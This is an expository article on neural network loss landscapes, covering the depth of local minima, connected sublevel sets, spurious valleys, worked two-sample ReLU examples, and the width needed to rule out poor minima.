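# Depth of local minima and connected sublevel sets in neural network training

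## Local minima, sublevel sets and the depth of a minimum

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes the parameters a little at a time until the function's outputs match a set of examples. The usual method measures the error on the examples, called the loss, works out which small change in the parameters would lower it fastest, makes that change and repeats. This method can stop at a poor local minimum, a point where no small change lowers the loss although much better settings exist elsewhere.

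Sun, Li and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks*, trace the study of the problem of local minima to the 1980s. They quote Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who complained in the expanded edition of *Perceptrons* that other researchers talked as if getting trapped were seldom serious. Training has proved easier than Minsky and Papert expected, and wide networks often reach the lowest loss possible. According to *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), early analyses used the mathematics of spin glasses, which are disordered magnets with rugged energy landscapes, and suggested that in high dimensions poor minima are exponentially rare and saddle points common. In the newer picture, the landscape has wide, connected valleys instead of separate basins.

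Whether that picture holds for a given network depends on three questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether some path leads from a poor point to a better one without the loss ever increasing. If no such path exists, the second is how high the loss must rise on the way to a better point. The third is whether training, which takes only small local steps, finds a route to a better point. The first two depend only on the shape of the loss, not on the training method, and a few definitions make them exact.

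### The loss as a function of the parameters

A single neuron takes a list x of n input numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed function σ, the activation, to the total. Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, write this as σ(w·x + b). A common activation is the ReLU, σ(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. A two-layer network of width m adds up m neurons that all receive the same input, each with its own output weight a:

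f(x; θ) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + a₂σ(w₂·x + b₂) + … + aₘσ(wₘ·x + bₘ)

Here θ stands for all m(n + 2) parameters. A network with 10 inputs and 100 neurons has 1,200 of them. Deeper networks use the outputs of one layer of neurons as the inputs of the next.

Given N training samples, each a pair of an input xᵢ and a desired output yᵢ, the training loss with squared error is

L(θ) = (1/N) · Σᵢ (f(xᵢ; θ) − yᵢ)²

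The samples stay fixed and θ varies, so L assigns a height to every point of a space with one dimension per network parameter. Gradient descent starts from some θ, usually random, and repeats the step θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where ∇L(θ) points in the direction of steepest increase and η is a small step size. Gradient flow is the idealisation in which the step size shrinks to zero and θ moves downhill continuously. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient at each step from a random batch of samples, which makes its path noisy.

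A stationary point is one where the gradient is zero, so gradient descent does not move from it. A point is a global minimum if no other point has lower loss, and a local minimum if no point in some small ball around it has lower loss. A local minimum is strict if the ball can be chosen so that every other point in it has higher loss, and non-strict if points of equal loss lie arbitrarily close, as on a plateau or along the floor of a trough. A saddle point is a stationary point that is neither a local minimum nor a local maximum.

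The difference between strict and non-strict local minima matters a great deal for ReLU networks. Doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias while halving its output weight does not change its contribution. Venturi, Bandeira and Bruna (2018) point out in *Spurious Valleys in Two-layer Neural Network Optimization Landscapes* that every parameter setting therefore lies on a surface of constant loss, often a large one, so no local minimum of such a network is strict. (A penalty on the size of the weights can change this, since rescaling changes the penalty.) Any useful notion of being trapped therefore has to apply to regions as well as to single points.

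### Sublevel sets, barriers and depth

For a number c, the sublevel set Ω(c) consists of every θ with L(θ) ≤ c. If groundwater rose to height c everywhere in the landscape, the sublevel set would be everything under water, which may be a single lake or several. A set is connected if a continuous path inside it joins any two of its points, and each separate lake is a connected component. Venturi and colleagues call a component that contains no global minimum a spurious valley. Every continuous path from a spurious valley of Ω(c) to a global minimum climbs above c.

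(Topologists use a slightly weaker definition of "connected", under which a closed set counts as connected unless it splits into two disjoint, non-empty closed parts. The two definitions agree for sets that finitely many polynomial inequalities describe, which includes the sublevel sets of a ReLU network with squared error.)

The barrier between two points A and B is how far the loss must rise above the higher endpoint on a path between them. *From Approximation Rates to Loss-Landscape Barrier Decay in Shallow ReLU Networks* (Baturin, 2026) defines it by considering the highest loss on each continuous path from A to B. The barrier is the lowest of these maxima minus the loss of the higher endpoint.

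barrier(A, B) = min over paths γ from A to B of [max of L along γ] − max{L(A), L(B)}

The depth of a local minimum p has the same form, except that the destination is now any point lower than p:

depth(p) = min over paths γ from p to a point with loss below L(p) of [max of L along γ] − L(p)

The depth of p is the smallest barrier between p and any point with lower loss. It is zero if some path from p reaches lower loss without ever going uphill. Strictly, both minima over paths should be infima, because on some landscapes paths can get arbitrarily close to the smallest value without any path attaining it.

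Barannikov, Korotin and colleagues (2019), in *Barcodes as summary of loss function's topology*, connect this formula to the rising water. As the level c passes L(p), a new component of the sublevel set appears at p. It grows until, at a saddle point q, it merges with a component that contains a lower minimum. The depth of p is L(q) − L(p). To see why, note that once the two components have met, a path through q connects p to the lower minimum, and the loss along it never exceeds L(q). At any level below L(q), the component around p contains no point lower than p, so no path that stays below L(q) can reach a lower loss. They call L(q) − L(p) an "obligatory penalty" for leaving p, since every path to a lower loss must climb at least that far above L(p).

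The lowest pass out of p's basin need not determine the depth of p. If that pass leads to a basin whose minimum is higher than L(p), the path must continue, and may have to cross a higher pass, before it reaches a point with loss below L(p). Depth is the inverted counterpart of a mountain's prominence, which is the least descent needed to get from its summit to higher ground.

Depth also differs from sharpness, the curvature of the loss around a minimum. Continuously stretching or bending the parameter space can make a narrow basin wide, but it does not change the losses along corresponding paths, so the depth stays the same.

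The term "depth" comes from work on simulated annealing, a search method that makes random uphill moves and gradually phases them out. In *Cooling Schedules for Optimal Annealing* (1988), Bruce Hajek proved that the depth of the deepest poor minimum determines how slowly the randomness has to fade for the search to end at a global minimum. Later work on annealing uses a "critical depth", which *Simulated annealing from continuum to discretization* (2021) describes as the largest hill on the way from a local minimum to the global one. The two measures can differ for a single minimum, because reaching a slightly lower point may take only a small climb while reaching the global minimum takes a large one. But their largest values over all poor minima are equal, at least when there are finitely many minima. Suppose no poor minimum has depth above D. A path from a poor minimum p can then reach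 a lower point by climbing at most D. The next climb is also at most D and starts from lower down, so the whole path to the global minimum never rises above L(p) + D.

### A tilted double well

The one-parameter loss f(x) = (x² − 1)² + 0.3x illustrates these ideas. Without the last term, its graph is a symmetrical W with equal minima at −1 and 1. The term 0.3x tilts the W so that the left side is lower. The derivative 4x³ − 4x + 0.3 is zero at three points. The global minimum is near x = −1.04, where f is about −0.31, and the poor minimum is near x = 0.96, where f is about 0.29. Between them, near x = 0.075, is a local maximum of height about 1.01, which in one dimension is the pass.

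| Level c | Sublevel set (points with f(x) ≤ c) | Number of pieces |
|---|---|---|
| −0.40 | empty | 0 |
| 0 | −1.27 to −0.73 | 1 |
| 0.294 | −1.36 to −0.56, and the single point 0.96 | 2 |
| 0.50 | −1.40 to −0.45, and 0.67 to 1.18 | 2 |
| 1.011 | −1.49 to 1.33, the two pieces touching at 0.075 | 1 |
| 1.10 | −1.50 to 1.35 | 1 |

The right-hand piece appears at 0.294 as a single point, widens as the level rises, and merges with the left-hand piece at 1.011. At every level from 0.294 up to the merger, it is a spurious valley. The depth of the poor minimum is the difference between these two levels, about 0.72. This is also the barrier between the two minima, because the barrier is measured from the higher endpoint. The climb from the global minimum to the merger level is about 1.32.

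The depth of a local minimum is separate from its quality. A minimum can be much worse than the global one but very shallow, or almost as good and very deep. In the tilted double well here, the poor minimum is 0.60 higher than the global one and has a depth of 0.72. *Global Convergence of Third-Order Langevin Dynamics for Non-Convex Optimization via Simulated Annealing* (2026) uses another tilted double well as a test case, in which the poor minimum is 0.194 higher than the global one and has a depth of 0.251.

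Gradient flow on this loss ends at 0.96 from every starting point to the right of the hump and at −1.04 from every starting point to its left. With one parameter, any path between these two minima must cross the hump. Each extra parameter gives a path another direction to move in, which may make it easy to go around the hump. This is the basic reason to expect larger networks to have shallower minima, though whether they do depends on the network.

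### Connected sublevel sets, spurious valleys and poor minima

Most theorems about loss landscapes establish that all sublevel sets are connected, that there are no spurious valleys, or that every local minimum is global. These properties sound similar, but they do not all imply one another.

If a global minimum exists, connected sublevel sets rule out spurious valleys, because each non-empty sublevel set has a single component and the global minimum lies in it. The converse fails even for a chain of two weights with no activation function, one sample and the loss (vw − 1)², an example used by Sun and colleagues. The global minima form the hyperbola vw = 1, with one branch where both weights are positive and one where both are negative. Any path between the branches crosses an axis, where v or w is zero and the loss equals 1, so the sublevel set for any non-negative level below 1 has two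 components. Each component contains global minima, so neither is a spurious valley, and every local minimum of this loss is global. Reaching a global minimum never requires crossing the barrier of height 1 between the branches.

Freeman and Bruna (2016) point out in *Topology and Geometry of Half-Rectified Network Optimization* that connected sublevel sets are sufficient to rule out poor minima but not necessary, because several isolated minima can have exactly the same loss. This happens naturally in networks, since swapping two neurons changes the parameters but not the function. Freeman and Bruna still consider this case brittle, because without connectedness a proof has to account for every separate minimum, of which there may be exponentially many, and check that they all have the same loss.

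Venturi and colleagues show that a loss has no spurious valleys exactly when every starting point has a continuous path to a global minimum along which the loss never rises. The idea is that, without spurious valleys, the component of the sublevel set containing the starting point also contains a global minimum, so some path leads there without exceeding the starting loss. If the loss falls and then rises again along that path, one can stop at the low point and repeat the argument from there.

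Either property rules out strict poor minima. Freeman and Bruna give a short proof for connected sublevel sets. Let p be a strict local minimum with loss λ, let g be a global minimum, and suppose that λ is greater than L(g). Both points belong to Ω(λ). If Ω(λ) is connected, a continuous path joins p to g and the loss along it never exceeds λ. But to leave p, the path must pass through a small ball around p in which every other point has loss above λ. This is a contradiction, so a strict local minimum must be global. In the groundwater picture, a strict poor minimum is an isolated puddle when it first appears, like the point 0.96 in the third row of the table, and one such puddle disconnects the set.

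The argument uses strictness only at the step where the path leaves p. If p lies on a plateau, the path can leave through points of equal loss, so there is no contradiction. For example, suppose a loss of one variable equals x² up to x = 1, stays flat at 1 until x = 2, and rises after that. Every sublevel set is an interval and therefore connected, yet x = 1.5 is a local minimum with a higher loss than x = 0. This minimum has depth zero, but gradient descent started there never moves.

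A single neuron can behave in the same way. Sun and colleagues take one sample, x = y = 1, and the activation σ(z) = −(z − 1)²/8, which gives the loss (1 + v(w − 1)²/8)² for an input weight w and an output weight v. At v = w = 1 the loss is 1, and no nearby point has a lower loss because the term added to 1 inside the bracket cannot be negative while v is positive. So this is a poor local minimum. Moving v from 1 to −1 with w fixed at 1 keeps the loss at 1, and then raising w to about 3.83 lowers it steadily to zero. The loss never rises along this path, but the first part is flat and passes through many other poor local minima, so gradient descent has no slope to follow there.

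*Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) contains a corollary about models whose loss depends on the parameters only through a polynomial map. From any non-optimal point, it gives a path to strictly lower loss along which the loss never rises. A remark after the proof notes that the part of the path where the loss is constant may leave every neighbourhood of the starting point, so the result does not exclude poor local minima, even though the title calls such landscapes benign.

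Connected sublevel sets still constrain a plateau. Freeman and Bruna observe that at least one point on the edge of a poor flat region must have points of lower loss right next to it. In the single-neuron example, the edge is the point v = 0, w = 1, a saddle from which the loss falls as soon as v turns negative and w moves off 1. To guarantee that gradient descent does not get stuck, they would want every point on the edge to have this property. This would hold if a path along which the loss strictly falls started from every non-optimal point, a condition that would also exclude non-strict poor minima.

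Even if every local minimum is global, some sublevel sets can be disconnected, as they are for the loss (vw − 1)². If the sublevel sets are also bounded, there are no spurious valleys, because a spurious valley would have a lowest point, and that point would be a local minimum that is not global. If they are unbounded, a spurious valley can slope downwards forever towards infinity and have no lowest point.

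### Losses whose stationary points are all global minima

A stronger hypothesis does give connected sublevel sets. A differentiable function is invex if every stationary point is a global minimum, which rules out saddles, local maxima and poor local minima. Convex functions are invex, and so are many functions that are far from convex. Thoma, Shen and He (2026) prove in *On the Connectedness of Sublevel Sets in Invex Optimization* that all sublevel sets of an invex function are topologically connected if the function is continuously differentiable and "increasing at infinity", meaning that for any point x, every point outside some bounded region has a higher value than x.

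Their proof uses a mountain pass theorem that Guy Katriel published in 1994. Roughly, if a set S separates two points, and the function on S exceeds its values at both points by a fixed margin, then some stationary point has a higher value than both. Suppose that a sublevel set Ω(c) of an invex function splits into two disjoint closed parts. We can enclose the parts in disjoint open regions and let S be everything outside both regions. The function exceeds c on S, and the growth condition prevents it from approaching c far away, so it exceeds c by a fixed margin. Katriel's theorem then gives a stationary point with value above c. But every stationary point of an invex function is a global minimum, so its value is at most c, a contradiction.

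The growth condition is necessary. Thoma and colleagues give the example f(x, y) = s(x)(y² − 1)², where s(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) increases from 0 to 1. Its only stationary points are the lines y = 1 and y = −1, where f is zero, so f is invex but its set of global minima is disconnected. The ridge between the lines has height s(x), which tends to zero as x goes to minus infinity. The lines are therefore connected within every sublevel set at a positive level, and the barrier between them is zero. No path achieves this barrier, so the definition must use an infimum over paths instead of a minimum.

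One corollary concerns the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, which optimisation theorists use to prove that gradient descent converges quickly. It requires the gradient to be large wherever the loss is far above its minimum. Specifically, the gradient's length raised to some power α must be at least a fixed multiple of L(θ) − min L. Thoma and colleagues show that if a continuously differentiable function satisfies this inequality with α above 1, and its set of global minima is bounded, then its sublevel sets are connected.

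Network losses seldom satisfy these hypotheses over the whole parameter space. The loss (vw − 1)² has a stationary point at v = w = 0 with loss 1, so it is not invex, and its global minima form the hyperbola vw = 1, which extends to infinity. Adding a small penalty λ(v² + w²) makes the loss tend to infinity as the weights do, but the origin is still a saddle and the sublevel sets at low levels still have two pieces.

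## A worked example with two data points and one, two or three neurons

The effect of width on depth and barriers is easiest to see in a network small enough to solve by hand. Take a two-layer ReLU network with a single input, m neurons and no biases,

f(x) = a₁·max(0, w₁x) + … + aₘ·max(0, wₘx)

and two training samples: x = 1 with target 1, and x = −1 with target 2. Since N = 2, the training loss is half the sum of the squared errors:

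L = ½(f(1) − 1)² + ½(f(−1) − 2)²

A right-hand neuron, with positive w, outputs aw at x = 1 and zero at x = −1. A left-hand neuron, with negative w, outputs a|w| at x = −1 and zero at x = 1. A neuron with w = 0 outputs zero at both. So f(1) is the sum of aw over the right-hand neurons, f(−1) is the sum of a|w| over the left-hand neurons, and a perfect fit requires at least one neuron of each kind.

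### One neuron

A single neuron can fit only one of the samples. If w is positive, f(−1) is zero and the second sample always contributes ½ · 2² = 2 to the loss. The best choice is aw = 1, which gives a loss of 2. If w is negative, the first sample always contributes ½, and the best choice, a|w| = 2, gives a loss of ½, the global minimum.

Any path from the right-hand side to the left-hand side crosses w = 0, where the network outputs zero everywhere and the loss is ½ + 2 = 2.5. Every point with loss below 2 lies on the left-hand side, so the poor minimum has a depth of at least 2.5 − 2 = 0.5. The following path never exceeds a loss of 2.5. Starting from w = a = 1, lowering a to zero raises the loss to 2.5. Changing w from 1 to −1 then has no effect because a is zero, and raising a to 2 lowers the loss to 0.5. The depth is therefore exactly 0.5, which is also the barrier from the poor minimum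 to the better one. The barrier in the opposite direction is 2.

The sublevel sets are empty below 0.5, have one connected piece from 0.5 up to 2, two from 2 up to 2.5, and one from 2.5 upwards. Petersen and Zech set a similar case as an exercise, with the hint that any path between a ReLU neuron with positive slope and one with negative slope must pass through a constant function.

The lowest points of the poor valley form the curve aw = 1, which extends to infinity in both directions. *On the Benefit of Width for Neural Networks* (Li, Ding and Sun, 2020) defines a basin as a closed and bounded region whose points all have lower loss than the points just outside it. The one-neuron loss has no poor basin by this definition because the valley is unbounded, even though the loss must rise by 0.5 to leave it.

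The points on the ridge w = 0 where a < 0 are also local minima. Moving w in either direction from such a point makes the output negative at one of the samples, where the target is positive, so the loss rises above 2.5. These minima have depth zero because a can increase past zero without changing the loss, and moving w in either direction then lowers the loss. They matter below because training can push neurons onto this ridge.

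Adding a bias would remove the obstacle. The neuron becomes a·max(0, wx + b), and we start from a = w = 1, b = 0, where the loss is 2. We first raise b to 1 while lowering a to ½, keeping a(w + b) equal to 1. The outputs at both samples do not change. We then lower w from 1 to −1 while raising b from 1 to 3. This keeps f(1) at 1 and raises f(−1) from 0 to 2, so the loss falls steadily to zero.

### Two neurons

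Without biases, a second neuron makes a perfect fit possible, but the poor minima remain. If both neurons are right-hand and a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ = 1, the loss is 2. Any sufficiently small change leaves both neurons right-hand, so the loss cannot fall below 2. All these points are therefore local minima, and together they form a plateau. Two left-hand neurons give a similar plateau at loss 0.5.

What changes is the depth. Three moves lead from the plateau at loss 2 to a perfect fit:

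| Move | w₁ | a₁ | w₂ | a₂ | Loss at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Shift the load onto neuron 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Turn the idle neuron 2 round | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| Raise its output weight | 1 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 0 |

The first move lowers a₂ and raises a₁ at matching rates, so f(1) stays at 1. Neuron 2 then has an output weight of zero, so its input weight can take any value without affecting the loss. During the last move the loss is ½(a₂ − 2)², which decreases throughout. The loss never rises along this path, so the poor minimum has depth zero.

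The same moves work from any starting point. If the neurons are on opposite sides, we fix their input weights. The loss is then convex in the output weights, so moving these in a straight line to their best values never raises it. If the neurons are on the same side, we transfer one neuron's contribution to the other, move the idle neuron to the opposite side, and proceed as before. A neuron with w = 0 is already idle, so its output weight can go to zero without changing the loss. Hence the two-neuron loss has no spurious valleys.

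Its sublevel sets are nevertheless not all connected. In a perfect solution, either neuron 1 fits the sample at x = 1 and neuron 2 fits the sample at x = −1, or the other way round. Both arrangements compute the same function. A loss below 0.5 requires both outputs to be positive, which takes one right-hand and one left-hand neuron. Any path from one arrangement to the other therefore passes through a point where the network cannot fit one of the samples at all, and the loss there is at least 0.5.

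A path between the mirror-image solutions exists whose maximum loss is exactly 0.5. We first lower the right-hand neuron's output weight to zero, which raises the loss to 0.5, and turn that neuron to the left. We then transfer the other neuron's contribution to it, keeping f(−1) at 2. Finally, we turn the now idle neuron to the right and raise its output weight until f(1) = 1. The barrier between the two solutions is therefore 0.5. Below that level, every non-empty sublevel set has two pieces, each containing perfect solutions, and from 0.5 upwards all sublevel sets are connected.

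Determinants give another way to see the separation. The hidden neurons' outputs form a 2 × 2 matrix, with a row for each sample and a column for each neuron. Swapping the neurons swaps the columns, which reverses the sign of the determinant. Any path between the two arrangements therefore passes through a point where the determinant is zero, and in this example it is zero exactly when the neurons are not on opposite sides. *A Note on Connectivity of Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* (Nguyen, 2021) uses this sign change to prove that larger networks can also have disconnected sets of perfect solutions.

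### Three neurons

With a third neuron, the other two can swap places without any rise in loss. Each row of this table gives the weights at the end of a move:

| Move | w₁, a₁ | w₂, a₂ | w₃, a₃ | Loss throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, with neuron 3 idle | 1, 1 | −1, 2 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Shift neuron 1's load onto neuron 3 | 1, 0 | −1, 2 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| Turn neuron 1 round | −1, 0 | −1, 2 | 1, 1 | 0 |
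| Shift neuron 2's load onto neuron 1 | −1, 2 | −1, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| Turn neuron 2 round | −1, 2 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| Shift neuron 3's load onto neuron 2 | −1, 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0 |

*Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape* (Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues, 2018) describes the same sequence for the XOR problem, in which the network must detect whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Two hidden neurons, Alice and Bob, cannot exchange roles without the network misclassifying at least one input on the way. Adding a helper neuron, Charlie, lets them do so without any misclassification. Charlie takes over Bob's role, Bob moves into Alice's, and Alice then takes Bob's original role from Charlie.

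Every sublevel set of the three-neuron loss is connected. Shifting the loads turns any perfect solution into one where each sample has its own neuron and the third neuron is idle. There are six ways to assign the two samples to three neurons. Moving a sample to the idle neuron changes one assignment into another, and these moves link all six in a ring. The perfect solutions therefore form a single connected set. Since every point also has a path to a perfect solution along which the loss never rises, any two points in a sublevel set can be joined inside it. Here three is N + 1, the width at which Nguyen proves connectedness for a broad class of networks.

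Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, prove a version of this for smooth activations. Suppose a two-layer network needs at least four neurons for a perfect fit, and its four-neuron solution is unique up to reordering the neurons. The reorderings give 4! = 24 isolated perfect solutions, and adding a fifth neuron joins them all into one connected set. They leave out the ReLU because its rescaling symmetry adds more perfect solutions, but the swap uses the same kinds of move.

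The swap still works with a penalty (λ/2)(w² + a²) on each neuron's weights, if λ is small. At a global minimum every neuron then has a = |w|, because balancing the two weights lowers the penalty without changing the output. An idle neuron must therefore have both weights equal to zero. A right-hand neuron can still shrink to zero and grow again on the left, and the total penalty of two balanced neurons on the same side depends only on their combined output. The sequence in the table can therefore be followed at constant loss, with the idle neuron held at zero. This agrees with *Exploring the loss landscape of regularized neural networks via convex duality* (2024), which proves that the set of global minima of a penalised two-layer ReLU network is connected whenever the width is at least N + 1.

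### Gradient flow can miss the way out

At width two or more, every point has a path to a perfect fit that never goes uphill. Gradient flow often does not follow one. To see why, consider a right-hand neuron and write e = 1 − f(1) for the error on the first sample. Gradient flow changes the output weight a at the rate ew and the input weight w at the rate ea. Adding and subtracting these gives

d(w + a)/dt = e(w + a)  and  d(w − a)/dt = −e(w − a)

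One of the factors w + a and w − a grows at the same relative rate as the other shrinks, so their product, w² − a², stays constant. *Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks for square loss* (2022) derives the same law for any number of inputs, with the squared length of the input weight vector in place of w².

If w is larger than |a| at the start, w + a and w − a are both positive. Each changes at a rate proportional to its own size, so neither can reach zero, and w stays positive. If this holds for every neuron, no neuron ever becomes a left-hand neuron, f(−1) remains zero, and the loss never falls below 2. For example, two neurons that both start at w = 1, a = 0 end at w ≈ 1.10, a ≈ 0.46, where each contributes 0.5 to f(1) and the loss is 2. Three moves lead from this point to a perfect fit, but gradient flow does not make them because they begin with a stretch of constant loss.

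This kind of start is common in small networks. Suppose all weights are drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and a common variance. Then w is positive with probability ½ and, independently, |a| is smaller than |w| with probability ½, so a neuron meets both conditions with probability ¼. All m neurons do so with probability 4⁻ᵐ, which is 1/16 at width two.

This is only a lower bound, because other starts fail too. The exact probability is easy to calculate when the starting weights are small enough that f(1) < 1 and f(−1) < 2, since no neuron then changes sides. A right-hand neuron with a > −w ends up contributing to f(1). If a < −w, w falls to zero and the neuron stays on the ridge of local minima at w = 0, where it contributes to neither sample. Left-hand neurons behave in the same way. A neuron therefore ends up contributing to f(−1) only if it starts on the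 left with a > −|w|, which has probability ½ × ¾ = 3/8. The loss stays at 2 or above if no neuron does this, which has probability (5/8)ᵐ. A perfect fit requires at least one contributing neuron on each side, which has probability 1 − 2(5/8)ᵐ + (1/4)ᵐ.

| | One neuron | Two neurons | Three neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible loss | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Greatest depth of a poor minimum | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
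| Barrier between global minima | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Chance of never getting below loss 2, lower bound | 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/64 |
| The same chance for small starts | 62.5% | 39% | 24% |
| Chance that a small start reaches loss 0 | 0% | 28% | 53% |

At width one, the global minima form a single curve, so the barrier between them is zero. At width two the barrier is 0.5, but this does not explain the failures in the last two rows, because training only needs to reach one of the two mirror-image solutions. Those failures happen even though every poor minimum has depth zero.

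The trapped networks also stay trapped under gradient descent with small enough finite steps. Nurisso, Leroy and Vaccarino (2024), in *Topological obstruction to the training of shallow ReLU neural networks*, caution that the conservation law holds only for gradient flow, and that finite steps, the optimiser Adam and penalties on the weights all break it. In this example, though, the networks stay trapped as long as the signs of w + a and w − a do not change. A gradient descent step of size η multiplies these two quantities by 1 + ηe and 1 − ηe, which are both positive when η|e| is below 1. SGD does not free the networks either, because the sample at x = −1 has zero gradient when every neuron is right-hand. Under gradient flow, a penalty λ(w² + a²) changes the two growth rates to e − 2λ and −e − 2λ, so the previously conserved quantity decays, but the signs still never change.

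*How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) gives a related example with more than one input. A single ReLU neuron must fit two samples with positive targets, whose inputs have a negative inner product. The neuron starts slightly active on one sample and slightly inactive on the other. Under a further condition on the inputs and a bound on the step size, gradient descent never activates the neuron on the inactive sample and converges to a poor local minimum.

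Adding a bias to each neuron removes the barrier at width one, as shown above, but gradient flow can still fail. Nurisso and colleagues find that with a bias the conservation law no longer prevents w from changing sign, since b can be non-zero while w passes through zero. But if every neuron starts with b < w, none is active at x = −1. Only the sample at x = 1 then contributes to the gradient, and it changes w and b at the same rate. So b − w stays constant, no neuron ever becomes active at x = −1, and the loss stays at 2 or above. With Gaussian initialization this happens with probability 2⁻ᵐ, which is larger than the bound of 4⁻ᵐ without biases.

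All these failures become rare as the width grows. By the formula for small starts, ten neurons without biases reach a perfect fit about 98% of the time. *Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly Interacting Data* (2025) considers a stricter condition for general data, that each sample has at least one neuron that starts active on it and has an output weight of the same sign as the target. The number of neurons needed to meet this condition with a given probability grows only with the logarithm of the number of samples. For two samples and a probability of 99%, 22 neurons are enough by its bound. *Geometry and Optimization of Shallow Polynomial Networks* (2025) finds the same pattern when the activation is an even power. At any width, gradient flow fails from starts where every output weight is positive and too large, relative to the input weights, ever to change sign, but such starts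 become less likely as neurons are added.

A path can exist without training finding it, as Şimşek and colleagues observed in a larger experiment. They generated data with a network of four hidden neurons and trained wider networks on it from 50 random starts. At width five, where their theorem connects the perfect solutions, only some runs found one, while at width 45 the runs found one consistently.

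## Two-layer networks and the width that rules out spurious valleys

In the two-sample example, every way out of a poor minimum started with one neuron taking over another's contribution without changing the loss. The idle neuron could then turn towards the sample that the network was missing. Venturi and colleagues generalise this to two-layer networks with any continuous activation. If the network has at least as many neurons as training samples, the loss has no spurious valleys, whatever the samples are. They also prove that, for any width, the loss of a ReLU network of that width has spurious valleys on some data. Both results use a measure of how many different functions the neurons can compute.

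### The intrinsic dimension of an activation

The network is f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x) + … + aₘσ(wₘ·x), with n inputs and no biases. Leaving out biases loses no generality, because a bias is the weight on an extra input that always equals 1. Each weight vector w gives one function of the input, σ(w·x). The functions that networks of any width can compute form a linear space, since adding two networks gives a wider network. Two numbers describe the size of this space.

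The upper intrinsic dimension is the ordinary dimension of this space, which is the number of neurons in a basis. A basis is a fixed set of neurons that can produce every function in the space when only the output weights vary. The lower intrinsic dimension is the largest width p for which p neurons can compute some function that p − 1 neurons cannot. If it is finite, that many neurons can compute any function in the space, provided the input weights can differ from function to function. The lower dimension is never larger than the upper.

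The upper and lower dimensions differ for the quadratic activation σ(z) = z². With two inputs, the space consists of all linear combinations of x₁², x₁x₂ and x₂², so the upper dimension is 3, but two neurons are enough to represent any one of these functions. For example, x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)². With n inputs, the network computes xᵀAx for a symmetric matrix A, which has n(n + 1)/2 free entries but only n orthogonal eigenvectors, so the upper dimension is n(n + 1)/2 and the lower dimension is n.

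The upper dimension also depends on the data, because two functions count as the same if they agree on every input in the data. On N samples, a function is a list of N numbers, so the upper dimension is at most N for any activation. If the inputs fill a continuous region, the upper dimension is finite for polynomial activations but infinite for most others. One exception is the ReLU with one-dimensional input and no bias. All its functions are combinations of max(0, x) and max(0, −x), so both dimensions are 2 however many samples there are.

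### Why N neurons are enough

Venturi and colleagues prove that the loss has no spurious valleys if the width m is at least the upper intrinsic dimension. With N samples, that dimension is at most N, so a width of N is always enough. They prove this by constructing a path from any starting point to a global minimum along which the loss never rises.

Let zⱼ be the list of neuron j's outputs on the N samples, so the network's outputs are a₁z₁ + … + aₘzₘ. Let V be the span of all the lists a neuron can produce as its input weights vary, and let q be its dimension, so that q ≤ N ≤ m.

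Suppose that the current lists z₁, …, zₘ do not span V. Choose r linearly independent lists among them with the same span as all m, so r is less than q. Each remaining list zⱼ is a linear combination of the chosen ones, with coefficients cⱼₖ. For each remaining neuron j, we move aⱼ steadily to zero while adding cⱼₖaⱼ to the output weight of each chosen neuron k at the same pace. The network's outputs do not change, so the loss stays constant, and m − r neurons end up idle.

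An idle neuron's input weights don't affect the loss, so we can move them anywhere. Since the possible lists span V, some q − r weight vectors give lists that complete the chosen r to a basis of V. We can assign these vectors to idle neurons because there are m − r of them, which is at least q − r.

The lists now span V, so some choice of output weights a* gives the best outputs the network can produce with any parameters. With the input weights fixed, the loss is a convex function of the output weights. Moving in a straight line from a to a* therefore never raises the loss and ends at a global minimum.

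Every poor minimum of such a network therefore has depth zero. The proof does not assume that the network can fit the data perfectly. If two samples have the same input but different targets, the lowest possible loss is positive, and the path still reaches it. The required width depends on the number of distinct inputs, not the number of samples.

The proof is less informative about training. The loss is constant during the first two stages, and Venturi and colleagues state that ruling out valleys does not guarantee convergence. They also warn against overinterpreting the landscapes of networks this wide. When N neurons have linearly independent output lists, the output weights alone can fit any targets, including random ones, so the argument does not depend on the structure of the problem.

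A perfect fit usually needs far fewer than N neurons. *A Combinatorial Perspective on the Optimization of Shallow ReLU Networks* (2022) gives a polynomial-time method that fits N samples in general position with 2⌈N/(n + 1)⌉ ReLU neurons, about twice the minimum that counting parameters allows. For 10,000 samples with 100 inputs each, this is 200 neurons, whereas the theorem on valleys requires 10,000. The fitted network tends to be very ill-conditioned, so the method is mainly of theoretical interest. But it shows that perfect solutions exist across a wide range of widths where the theorem does not guarantee a downhill path to them.

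### Polynomial activations

If the activation is a polynomial of degree d, a fixed width can rule out spurious valleys for every data distribution, including continuous ones. The upper dimension is at most the number of monomials the network can produce. The number of monomials of degree i in n variables is the binomial coefficient C(n + i − 1, i), and the bound adds these up over the degrees i that appear in the activation. Venturi and colleagues start the sum at degree 1, but a constant term in the activation adds one more dimension. The total grows like nᵈ. With 10 inputs, the bound is 55 for σ(z) = z² and 220 for σ(z) = z³.

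For the quadratic activation with squared error and a single output, they lower the requirement to 2n + 1 neurons, where n is the number of inputs. This is less than n(n + 1)/2 when there are at least four inputs. With 100 inputs, the requirement falls from 5,050 neurons to 201.

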